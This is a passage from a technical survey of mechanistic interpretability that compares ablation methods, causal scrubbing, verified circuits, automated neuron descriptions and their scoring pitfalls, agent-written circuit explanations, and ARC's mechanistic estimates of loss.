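Suppose a head outside the circuit adds 5 to some number on every sentence, and a later part of the network depends on that 5. Setting the head's output to zero breaks the network, so the head seems essential. Replacing the output with its average leaves the 5 in place, so the head seems irrelevant. Both results are correct, because zeroing removes the head's whole output, while averaging and resampling remove only what varies among the chosen inputs. The choice of inputs therefore helps to define the task. With Wang's three-name sentences, for example, the circuit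 has to identify which name is repeated, but it does not have to establish that a name should come next.

Researchers must also decide whether to ablate whole parts or single connections, whether to do so at every token, and whether to remove the circuit or everything else. They can start from a normal input and damage it, or start from an altered input and restore the original values. This last choice matters because restoring a circuit's original values lets information from the original input pass through connections outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven published studies and found that no two were the same.

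Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections instead, the circuit's median score was well above 100 per cent. A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit's output favours the right name more strongly than the whole model's does, so the circuit must be missing something that normally reduces this effect.

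Makou and colleagues measured how much a test's result can depend on whether it keeps individual connections or whole parts. In five Pythia models, they took the connections that appeared in every circuit for a copying task. Keeping only those connections gave the models an accuracy between 12 and 62 per cent, while keeping every connection leaving the same parts gave between 51 and 99 per cent. Most studies use the second, easier test.

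The replacement value made an even bigger difference. In the four larger models, the full circuits for this task averaged 88 to 96 per cent accuracy with resampling. With averages, accuracy across all five models was 14 to 68 per cent, and with zeros, accuracy in the larger models fell to near chance. Makou and colleagues had used resampling to find the circuits, so testing with it was bound to favour them. Most published circuits have the same advantage, because researchers usually test them with the kind of ablation they used to find them. A faithfulness score in a catalogue therefore means little unless the entry includes the method used to measure it.

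### Testing the description as well as the location

Ablation can show that a part matters, but not that its description is correct. *Causal scrubbing*, a method that Chan, Garriga-Alonso and others introduced in 2022, tests the description. If the description is right, certain inputs should be interchangeable for that part. Researchers therefore replace the part's value on one input with its value on a random input from the same interchangeable group. If the network's behaviour changes, the description is wrong or incomplete.

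The two-neuron XOR network from earlier is a good test case. Its output is A − 2B, and B is 1 only when both inputs are on. Under the arithmetic description, A counts how many inputs are on, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are interchangeable for A, and swapping A's value between them never changes the output. Under the logical description, A shows only whether at least one input is on, so (1, 1) belongs in the same group. But if the real input is (1, 1) and A takes its value from (1, 0), the output is 1 − 2 = −1 instead of 0. If all four inputs are equally common, random swaps within the logical description's groups make the output wrong a third of the time.

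Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a smaller scale. They believed that the duplicate token and induction heads pass on where the repeated name first appeared rather than which name it was. When they replaced these heads' outputs with the outputs from a sentence that repeated a different name in the same place, the effect was less than 8 per cent of the effect of replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs. With sentences that changed the position signal, it was at least 88 per cent. This is much better evidence for the description than the faithfulness score, which would have been the same whatever the heads passed on.

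The full method takes a lot of computation because it treats every path through the network separately. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip the layer, so there are 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths through the attention heads alone. Miller and colleagues left such tests out of their experiments, noting that they are often impractical.

Causal scrubbing also can't detect a description that is too detailed. Under the description "This neuron outputs whatever it outputs on this exact input", no two inputs are interchangeable, so there is nothing to swap and the description always passes. A useful catalogue entry has to pass while treating many inputs as interchangeable.

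### Proving that a circuit works

The tests so far check a circuit on a finite number of examples and replacement values. Hadad and colleagues instead used verification software to prove that circuits in small image networks stay accurate over a continuous range. They proved two kinds of statement:

- *Input robustness*: for every input within a distance ε of a chosen image, the circuit's output is within δ of the whole network's. The parts outside the circuit stay fixed at zero.
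- *Ablation robustness*: on the chosen images, the circuit's output is within δ of the network's for all the values that the parts outside it could take on inputs within a given range.

To prove the first statement, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network that takes a single input and produces both outputs. The software then checks whether any allowed input could make the outputs differ by more than δ. To find a circuit, they remove parts one at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

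The table compares these circuits with ones found by the same procedure but checked only on the images themselves. "Filters" are neurons that a network applies at every position in an image:

| Network | Parts | Size when checked on images only | Share of those that are robust | Size with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | About 30 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
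| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most of the ordinary circuits failed on some input very close to the images used to find them. Including about one to three more parts fixed this, so the guarantee adds little length.

But each circuit applies only to a group of three images, which in the classification networks all show the same class, and to tiny changes in their pixels. For the digits, ε was only 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised it to 0.05, none of the ordinary circuits were robust, and the proven circuits grew to about 29 neurons, nearly the whole network. In the experiment on ablation robustness, the circuits for small photographs had about 66 of the 72 filters, so readers would learn little from seeing them listed, even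 though including almost everything is safe.

The proofs also don't guarantee that a circuit is the smallest possible. Removing one part at a time can stop too early, as it did in the six-part XOR network, because a smaller circuit may work even when the circuits in between do not.

Hadad and colleagues show that this problem disappears if the proof covers both kinds of robustness and the range of replacement values is wide enough. A part that is put back into the circuit takes its true value, which the proof has already covered, so the larger circuit must work too. A single pass then produces a subset-minimal circuit, meaning that no group of parts can be removed from it. The argument assumes that any values the parts can take separately can also occur together.

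To get closer to the smallest circuit, they looked for *blocking sets*, groups of parts whose joint removal breaks the network's performance. Every working circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is the smallest circuit. They searched only for blocking sets of up to three parts, which gives a size that no working circuit can be smaller than. Some of the circuits they found were exactly that size.

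Their largest network has 72 parts, while GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Verification software can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but transformers, the networks used for language models, are still difficult to verify. For now, catalogues of language model circuits have to rely on tests that check only a sample of cases.

### When two circuits are the same mechanism

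If a circuit is a fact about the network, another search should find it. Makou and colleagues tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a text. Each text had five random words, a sixth word to remember, ten more random words, and then the first five again, after which the model should predict the sixth.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they appear in Pythia's training data. In four conditions, every word in a text came from the same band, and a fifth condition mixed the bands. Since the rule is the same for rare and common words, any difference between the circuits must come from the words themselves or from the search. The researchers ran the search three times for each condition in each of five models, using new words every time, and got 75 circuits. The search went through the connections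 and removed each one whose ablation hardly changed the model's predictions.

The overlap columns below give the connections that two circuits share as a fraction of those in either:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
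| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. Someone who looked only at the connections might conclude that the models handle rare and common words with partly separate mechanisms.

*Transfer efficiency* tests that conclusion. Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in all five conditions, added those found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 points on the others, so connections that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

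The researchers also replaced each model's internal state on a text from one band with its state on a text from another band. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the second text at least 94 per cent of the time, about as often as when both texts came from the same band.

Even repeated searches within a band gave different lists of connections. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three circuits for the same band, but each circuit worked about as well on the others' texts as on its own. Makou and colleagues think the model has several routes to the same answer, and that small differences in the data determine which of them the search keeps.

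A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected a real one. Small networks were therefore trained to follow two rules, copying from the text or looking up the answer in a memorised table, with the first token of the text indicating which to use. In six of these networks, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and lookup on MLP layers. Circuits found for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits found by repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

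The result for word frequency is therefore fairly strong, but the circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92 per cent on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 72 per cent on the rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. A second task, choosing between "is" and "are", makes that explanation plausible, because rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on it and the pattern reversed in four of the five models. The main finding also held on that task. The search could also have missed differences that depend on token position, because it kept or dropped each connection at all positions together.

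Two circuits that look different can be a single mechanism. A catalogue that listed them separately would be longer than necessary and misleading about how the network is organised. Running each circuit on the other's examples would catch many such cases. Rai and colleagues found the opposite problem, a single circuit that combined two mechanisms.

Repeating the search also helps show which connections to list. Makou and colleagues recommend running it at least three times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. In every model but the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. They included the heads that researchers already associated with copying, such as induction heads. But finding the 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours, or nearly 10 hours each. At that rate, running three searches for each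 of 1,000 tasks would take about 29,000 GPU hours, even for models this small.

### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A circuit can be easy to find again because the network uses it for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for this problem in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

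For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every part of the model and took the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of parts that appeared in at least half of the 1,000 example circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the parts, and once with individual neurons. They used two scoring methods, integrated gradients and *relevance patching*, a single-pass method like the one Arora and colleagues used.

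The table gives the result for integrated gradients first and relevance patching second:

| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | 89%, 78% | 4%, 5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points, 5.4 points | 29.4 points, 26.8 points |

The circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples, but with integrated gradients, ablating another task's circuit typically hurt a task about as much as ablating its own. The neuron circuits mattered mainly for their own task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

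The size of the parts explains some of this. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP layers, so the top 10 per cent is about 23 parts. With integrated gradients, more than 93 per cent of the parts in the Gemma models' circuits were MLP layers, which at that rate is about 22 of the 23. Any two sets of 22 layers chosen from 26 share at least 18, so even circuits for unrelated tasks had to overlap heavily. Each layer also contains thousands of neurons, so setting a whole layer to zero is likely to damage many abilities at once.

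Li and Subramani also separated the parts that two tasks shared from the parts that only one used. For most tasks, ablating the unique parts damaged other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception, since ablating its unique parts removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition but about 25 per cent on the other tasks.

These results are also a reason for caution about earlier findings of shared circuits. For example, Merullo and others (2024) found that in GPT-2 medium, the circuits for the indirect-object task and a task about coloured objects shared about 78 per cent of their heads. The model might use the same algorithm for both tasks, or it might need those heads for almost any text. Ablating the shared heads and testing the model on an unrelated task would help to distinguish these explanations.

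The neuron circuits can still be useful, even though neurons recurred much less than heads and layers at every circuit size from 1 to 30 per cent. The neurons that recurred in at least half the examples were a small part of each example's circuit, but ablating them usually did far more damage than ablating the same number of other neurons. One exception was the indirect-object task, where ablating them made no difference, perhaps because the model relies mostly on attention heads for that task. A catalogue entry for a task could therefore list the recurring neurons and how often each one matters, but it would omit most of what the model does on any particular example.

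Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features did not solve the problem either. In a preliminary test on one model, Gemma 2 2B, they were about as specific to their tasks as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

The parts listed in a circuit's entry can depend more on the scoring method than on the task being studied. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and layers had an average overlap of only 0.23, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

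In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts (14 MLP layers and three attention heads) appeared in the circuits found with integrated gradients for all six tasks. One head sends most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, as heads in language models often do, and the other two attend to whichever words matter for the task. A catalogue could describe these parts once, as general machinery, instead of repeating them in the entry for every task.

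## Writing the descriptions and testing them

Describing by hand what each listed part does is slow. For *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an expert spent six hours describing 100 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The model has 458,752 neurons, and each needs two descriptions, one for each sign of its activation. At the expert's pace, describing them all would take about 55,000 hours, or roughly 30 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore use language models to write most of the descriptions.

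### Using one language model to describe another

A 2023 project at OpenAI introduced the method that most later work follows:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and save the passages on which the neuron's activation is highest.
2. Show some of these passages to a language model, the *explainer*, and ask it what they have in common.
3. Give the explainer's description to a second model, the *simulator*, along with some new passages. The simulator predicts the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
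4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The correlation is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and about 0 when the two are unrelated. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 10. A prediction of 0, 0, 0 and 5 scores 1, because correlation ignores the overall scale. A prediction of 0, 0, 5 and 5 scores 0.58.

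OpenAI's researchers used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator, and described about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The average score was 0.151.

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce used an improved version of this method to describe every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The explainer wrote 25 descriptions of each neuron's positive activations and 25 of its negative ones, and they kept the highest-scoring description from each set. They trained the explainer on its own best earlier descriptions. They also trained a small model to act as the simulator, because large ones were too slow. The database cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

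Writing several descriptions helps because the first can be badly wrong. One neuron in the last layer fired on an all-capitals notice to shareholders, a software bug report, and passages in Russian and Italian. One of the explainer's descriptions, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored 0.01. Another, that the neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. Someone who looked only at the topics of the passages would probably have missed the shared fragments.

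On 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored an average of 0.61 and the human expert's 0.55. The expert could see the scores and revise the descriptions to improve them. But the simulator had learned from descriptions much like the automated ones, which may have given the automated ones an advantage. With an ordinary language model as the simulator, the automated descriptions still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34, but the drop in both averages shows how much a score depends on the simulator.

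### What a high score can hide

To save money, researchers score each description on a handful of passages. OpenAI used ten per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Huang, Geiger and colleagues explained in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) how this can miss a serious error. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong, but the test can expose the error only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of finding one among the five is about 0.5 per cent, so the description will almost always get a perfect score.

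The way researchers prepare the passages can also give away the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined scores stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts neurons and learned features from many models. Many of the scores come from a test called *fuzzing*, in which a language model reads a description and a passage with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. The right answer is yes if the feature is active on the marked tokens, and no if the feature is inactive and the software has marked tokens at random. A stored run has 20 "yes" passages and five "no" passages, so Chen measured balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds equal weight.

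The software usually marked more tokens in the inactive passages, averaging 3.6 compared with 1.9 in the active ones. Within a run, every inactive passage had the same number of marks. Chen therefore wrote a rule that labels a passage "no" if it has that number of marks and "yes" otherwise, without using the description or the passage's text. Across 500 features from GPT-2 small, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions and 0.5 for guessing.

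The rule needed the number of marks in advance. A version that used only the unlabelled marks still scored 0.902 on 500 other features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. OpenAI's 2023 data have a similar weakness. The files list the five strongest passages first, and on 400 neurons a rule based only on this order had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, while GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.160.

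When Chen removed the clues from the marks, the score of the one model retested barely changed, so these results don't show that the language models were relying on the clues. But a score of 0.84 is not impressive when a rule that uses no description can reach 0.97. A better check is whether the score falls when the simulator gets a description of a different feature. On ordinary passages cut at random points, one simulator's average correlation was 0.331 when it had the right descriptions and 0.013 when they were shuffled. The descriptions therefore contain real information, though they leave most of the variation in activations unpredicted.

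Transluce did not cut its passages around the strongest activation, so it avoided one of the clues Chen found. But it scored each description on 20 passages with very high activations and five random ones. A simulator could get part of its score by recognising which passages belonged to the first group, even if it could not tell which tokens made the neuron fire.

### Describing neurons by how the network uses them

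The passages that activate a neuron most strongly show what makes it fire, but not what the rest of the network does with its output. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire studied both in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model from Alibaba. Each MLP layer in such a model divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts.

They first tested how many activations a description needs to cover. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero, which caused the 2.9 per cent rise in loss mentioned earlier. If the loss were 2, it would rise by 0.058, making the correct next token about 6 per cent less probable on a typical prediction. This average effect is small, but it can hide larger damage to a few difficult predictions.

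The model also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues kept all of its neurons. inneratom-ai calculated that, with these included, the model was keeping about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs only about 12 per cent to stay within the same rise in loss. The basic finding still holds, though it is less striking.

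Tigges and colleagues then traced the *subcircuits* around each neuron. For a particular firing, a subcircuit consists of the earlier neurons that drive the neuron and the later ones that use its output. The researchers grouped similar subcircuits into *modes*, each corresponding to one job the neuron does.

Suppose a neuron fires on "Paris" in both a travel guide and a Greek myth. In the travel guide, earlier neurons for France drive it, and later neurons use its output to predict French place names. In the myth, earlier neurons for Troy drive it, and later neurons use its output to predict "Helen". This neuron has two modes. But if the same earlier neurons drive it in both passages by detecting the spelling, and the same later neurons use its output to predict a capital letter, it has only one mode, even though the passages mean different things.

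Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. An entry for such a neuron can list both modes and how much each one matters. This partly solves the problem with Arora's verb circuit, where researchers could say what each neuron did for verbs but not what it did elsewhere.

The number of modes still depends on how similar two subcircuits must be to count as one. But comparing subcircuits is less open to wishful thinking than asking whether two topics seem related, because the similarity has to be present in the network's connections. Those connections are hard to trace accurately, though, and any tracing error would carry over into the modes.

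Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the router. If it sends mostly computer code to one expert, the neurons there may look specialized in code only because they receive little else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that sorting the tokens with a standard clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective as sorting them with the router did. It has not repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the router's choices depend less on which token it receives.

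### Goodfire's tests of its descriptions

Goodfire wrote the descriptions with research agents, which are language models that can run their own experiments, and has published a browsable atlas of the neurons. Tigges and colleagues tested whether a language model could use the descriptions to predict when a neuron fires, simulate its activations and write text that excites it.

A language model read a description of a neuron and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. This contrast is easy because random text is usually unrelated to the description. For the Colorado neuron, even the vague description "places in America" would rule out most random text. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would be a harder test.

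An accuracy of 95 per cent may also be too low for finding rare firings. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the model is right 95 per cent of the time, both when the neuron fires strongly and when it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the model would correctly flag 95 of the 100 with strong firings. It would also wrongly flag about 5,000 others, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged passages would contain a strong firing.

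**Simulating activations.** Ablating a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. Tigges and colleagues replaced the missing activations with ones that a language model had predicted, token by token, from the neuron's description. In passages where the neuron fired strongly, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible repair would lower it by 0.08, the simulated activations would lower it by about 0.058.

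This test is much harder because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. Errors count more where the network depends on the neuron, and not at all if they don't affect the model's output. But the figure is for damage from ablating a single neuron. If researchers simulated thousands of neurons at once, later neurons would receive slightly wrong inputs, and the errors could build up.

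**Writing text that excites the neuron.** A language model given the descriptions could write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description identifies something the neuron responds to, because a vague topic is unlikely to produce a record activation. It is weaker evidence that the description is complete, because someone who knew only about the Colorado mode could write a record-breaking passage about Colorado without discovering that the neuron also responds to tornadoes. The test is also easier to pass if the writer can try many passages and see how the neuron responds to each.

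All three results are about strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Descriptions are also most accurate in those ranges, which helps anyone making a catalogue.

However, those percentiles come from a particular collection of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one of the original reasons for studying networks was to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations, and asks whether results on ordinary text carry over to unusual prompts. A neuron that rarely matters on web pages might matter a lot when someone tries to make the model misbehave.

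### How descriptions go wrong

The most detailed published error rates are for OpenAI's 2023 descriptions. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of these from the top 0.6 per cent, all with scores of at least 0.8. They had a language model list words and phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large collection of text for phrases that made each neuron fire, and checked whether these fitted its description.

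The neurons fired on 64 per cent of the phrases their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only 50 per cent of the phrases that made the neurons fire. A neuron with the description "four-digit years" fired on 1959 but not on 2003. Another, supposedly for reflexive pronouns such as "themselves", did not fire on "herself" but did fire in a sentence about twisting a doorknob. Among these 300 neurons, a higher score did not mean fewer errors.

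Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so a description could be right about every strong activation and still score badly on their test. The figures also come from an old explainer and an old model, which makes them a poor guide to the error rate in Goodfire's atlas. They do show that even the best-scoring descriptions can predict activations that don't occur and miss ones that do.

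Newer descriptions can contain similar mistakes. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from learned features. Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to instructions for web development, but passages written to fit that description did not activate it at all. Passages written to fit a narrower description, about the programming language Dart and some of its components, activated it strongly. The second feature was originally described as "third-person singular verbs", but it actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *SAEExplainer* presents a rival explainer and selects these examples to show it at its best, so we cannot infer from them how common such errors are.

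Consider a made-up neuron that fires on any mention of a tornado. Goodfire's three tests would expose some errors in its description more easily than others:

| Error | Example | Predicting firing against random text | Simulating strong activations | Writing text that excites the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | "Weather" | Likely to miss it, since few random passages are about weather | May expose it, if a passage also mentions rain | Likely to expose it, if the writer chooses rain |
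| Too narrow | "Tornadoes in Kansas" | Exposes it if the test includes tornadoes elsewhere | Exposes it in the same cases | Misses it |
| True of strong activations only | "Tornadoes", when it also responds weakly to any spinning object | Misses it unless the test includes weak activations | Misses it | Misses it |
| Silent about the effect | "Tornadoes", with no mention that it makes "shelter" more likely | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

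Descriptions that hold only for strong activations are especially a problem when researchers start from a behaviour and look for the neurons behind it. Choi and colleagues found that the neurons that contributed most to a behaviour sometimes had activations well below those in the passages used to describe them. In such cases, the description in their database might be accurate for the neuron's strongest activations but irrelevant to the behaviour. This is consistent with Goodfire's result, because an activation can be above the 97th percentile and still be far weaker than the top 20 in a huge collection of text.

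A description can be correct in everything it states and still omit the neuron's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap looked up the Transluce description of the neuron that promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author. The description lists what makes the neuron fire but doesn't mention "John", so someone searching the database for neurons that help the model produce that name would not find this one.

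One remedy is to write two descriptions. *ADAG* (2026) has one language model describe the text that activates a neuron, and another describe the words the neuron makes more or less likely. The second model works from scores between −10 and 10, where negative scores mean the neuron makes a word less likely. A person reading both descriptions can see when a neuron activates on one thing and promotes another.

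Statements about effects need their own tests. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one it has for 1999 should change the answer from 2024 to 2000. They found no evidence that individual neurons controlled the model's output in the way their descriptions implied. This negative result is hard to interpret, because a network can spread one fact over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that those neurons generally represent related concepts. A neuron could therefore help represent the year without being able to change the answer alone.

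### Agents that explain whole circuits

Descriptions of single neurons do not explain how the parts of a circuit work together. Transluce acknowledges that its descriptions cover what a model represents, not how it computes one thing from another. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could explain how a circuit's parts work together once the circuit had been located.

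For most circuits nobody knows the right explanation, so Khan and colleagues used 84 small transformers whose circuits are known in advance. Researchers had written a short program for each task, used a compiler to turn it into network weights, and retrained the network so that its weights looked more natural while the circuit stayed the same. The 84 circuits have 163 components, each an attention head or an MLP layer. Khan and colleagues used the programs to write a correct description of each component and to give its role one of five labels.

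The HyVE agent examines one component at a time. It writes and runs code to observe the component, proposes a hypothesis, and designs an intervention to test it. If the evidence is against the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times. After examining every component, it chooses a label and writes a description for each one, then works out what the whole circuit does.

One network calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the sequence c, x, a, its outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The agent noticed that the first MLP layer behaved differently on "x" than on other letters, and guessed that the layer detects "x". To test this, the agent planned to swap the layer's activations between the two kinds of letter. If the guess is right, giving the final "a" the activations of an "x" should change the last output from 1/3 to 2/3.

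Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. The soundness ratings in this table come from a sample of 17 components, and the other rows from the full set:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks correctly identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
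| Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The labels are the least demanding measure, because an agent that always chose the most common label would be right 44 per cent of the time. The descriptions were much weaker, but Khan and colleagues scored them harshly on purpose, having two language models judge each one and keeping the lower score. People who rated a sample largely agreed with the result.

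The three stronger agents nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but they had most of their trouble testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed, often because it mixed up array dimensions or misused a software library. Other tests did not match the hypothesis. One agent claimed that an MLP layer detects spam by combining information from earlier words, then planned to ablate a neuron and see whether performance dropped. A drop would show that the neuron matters but not where its information comes from.

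An agent can also get the right answer without looking at the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, without imposing HyVE's procedure. It identified the task about 77 per cent of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model. But it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. It relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other 4 it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. As with Chen's rule for counting marks, a good score on the final answer does not show that an explanation came from the right evidence.

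The last experiment used a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. Three people rated the descriptions of its ten components:

| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had identified the most tasks in the small networks but did worst here. It often assumed that a component helped to produce the answer because the answer was visible in the component's output, even when intervening on the component had little effect. Claude recognised these components as redundant. One circuit is too few to rank the models, but it suggests that success on the small networks may not carry over to ordinary ones. Khan and colleagues recommend using agents to propose roles and design tests for human researchers, and keeping failed and unfinished experiments visible to those researchers.

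## Measuring what the catalogue leaves unexplained

Even if every description in a catalogue were correct, the number of described parts would not show how well anyone understood the network. In the two-neuron XOR network, neuron A counts how many of the two inputs are on, and neuron B is 1 only when both are on. Those descriptions cover every neuron. But they are just as true of a network that computes OR, because the two networks differ only in one weight:

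XOR = A − 2B

OR = A − B

Someone with only the descriptions could not tell which network they came from. The missing weight is easy to look up in a network of two neurons, but a large language model has billions of weights.

Feature splitting also inflates the count. When one well-labelled feature becomes ten, the catalogue gains nine entries and perhaps very little understanding.

For sparse autoencoders, researchers often report how much of the model's performance survives when the learned features replace the real activations:

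loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with features) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor replacement scores well. Suppose the original loss is 2, zeroing the activations raises it to 12, and using the features gives 2.5. The score is 95 per cent, because the features avoid 9.5 of the 10 points of added loss. Bushnaq points out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2 is also much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5, since the last improvements take the most training. A dictionary might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit.

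### Explanations as estimates

In *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead treats an explanation of a model as a *mechanistic estimate* of the model's loss, a prediction worked out from the weights without averaging over sample runs. ARC judges the explanation by how good the estimate is.

For example, suppose a neuron outputs max(0, z), where z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Calculus gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging its outputs on 100 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.06, and would not depend on knowing why the average is what it is, as the calculation does.

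The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains the idea with an example. A rough argument says that a network's average output should be 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 sampled inputs. A sampling method would give an average of 1, while a mechanistic method would give 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of input bits, because there is no structural reason to think that the other inputs resemble those 100. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, applies the same rule to every part of the network. If two neurons' activations are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimate still can't assume that they are correlated in general.

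One way to judge an estimate is by its error for a given amount of computation. Sampling sets the standard:

expected squared error of sampling = variance of the output / number of runs

ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling in the same time, if it has a suitable explanation roughly no larger than the network. It calls this the *matching sampling principle*. As first stated, the principle had a loophole because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore requires the method to use the same explanation to answer many related questions about the network, chosen at random.

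Structure can give a mechanistic method a large advantage on rare events. Suppose a failure happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The failure then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs to observe it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability with about a million runs and multiply the results.

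A summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents the matching sampling principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. This definition would have to be partial for now, because the principle itself uses the word "mechanistic". Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question.

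### Counting surprise in bits

ARC's second yardstick, *surprise accounting*, asks how surprising the network's behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the formula:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

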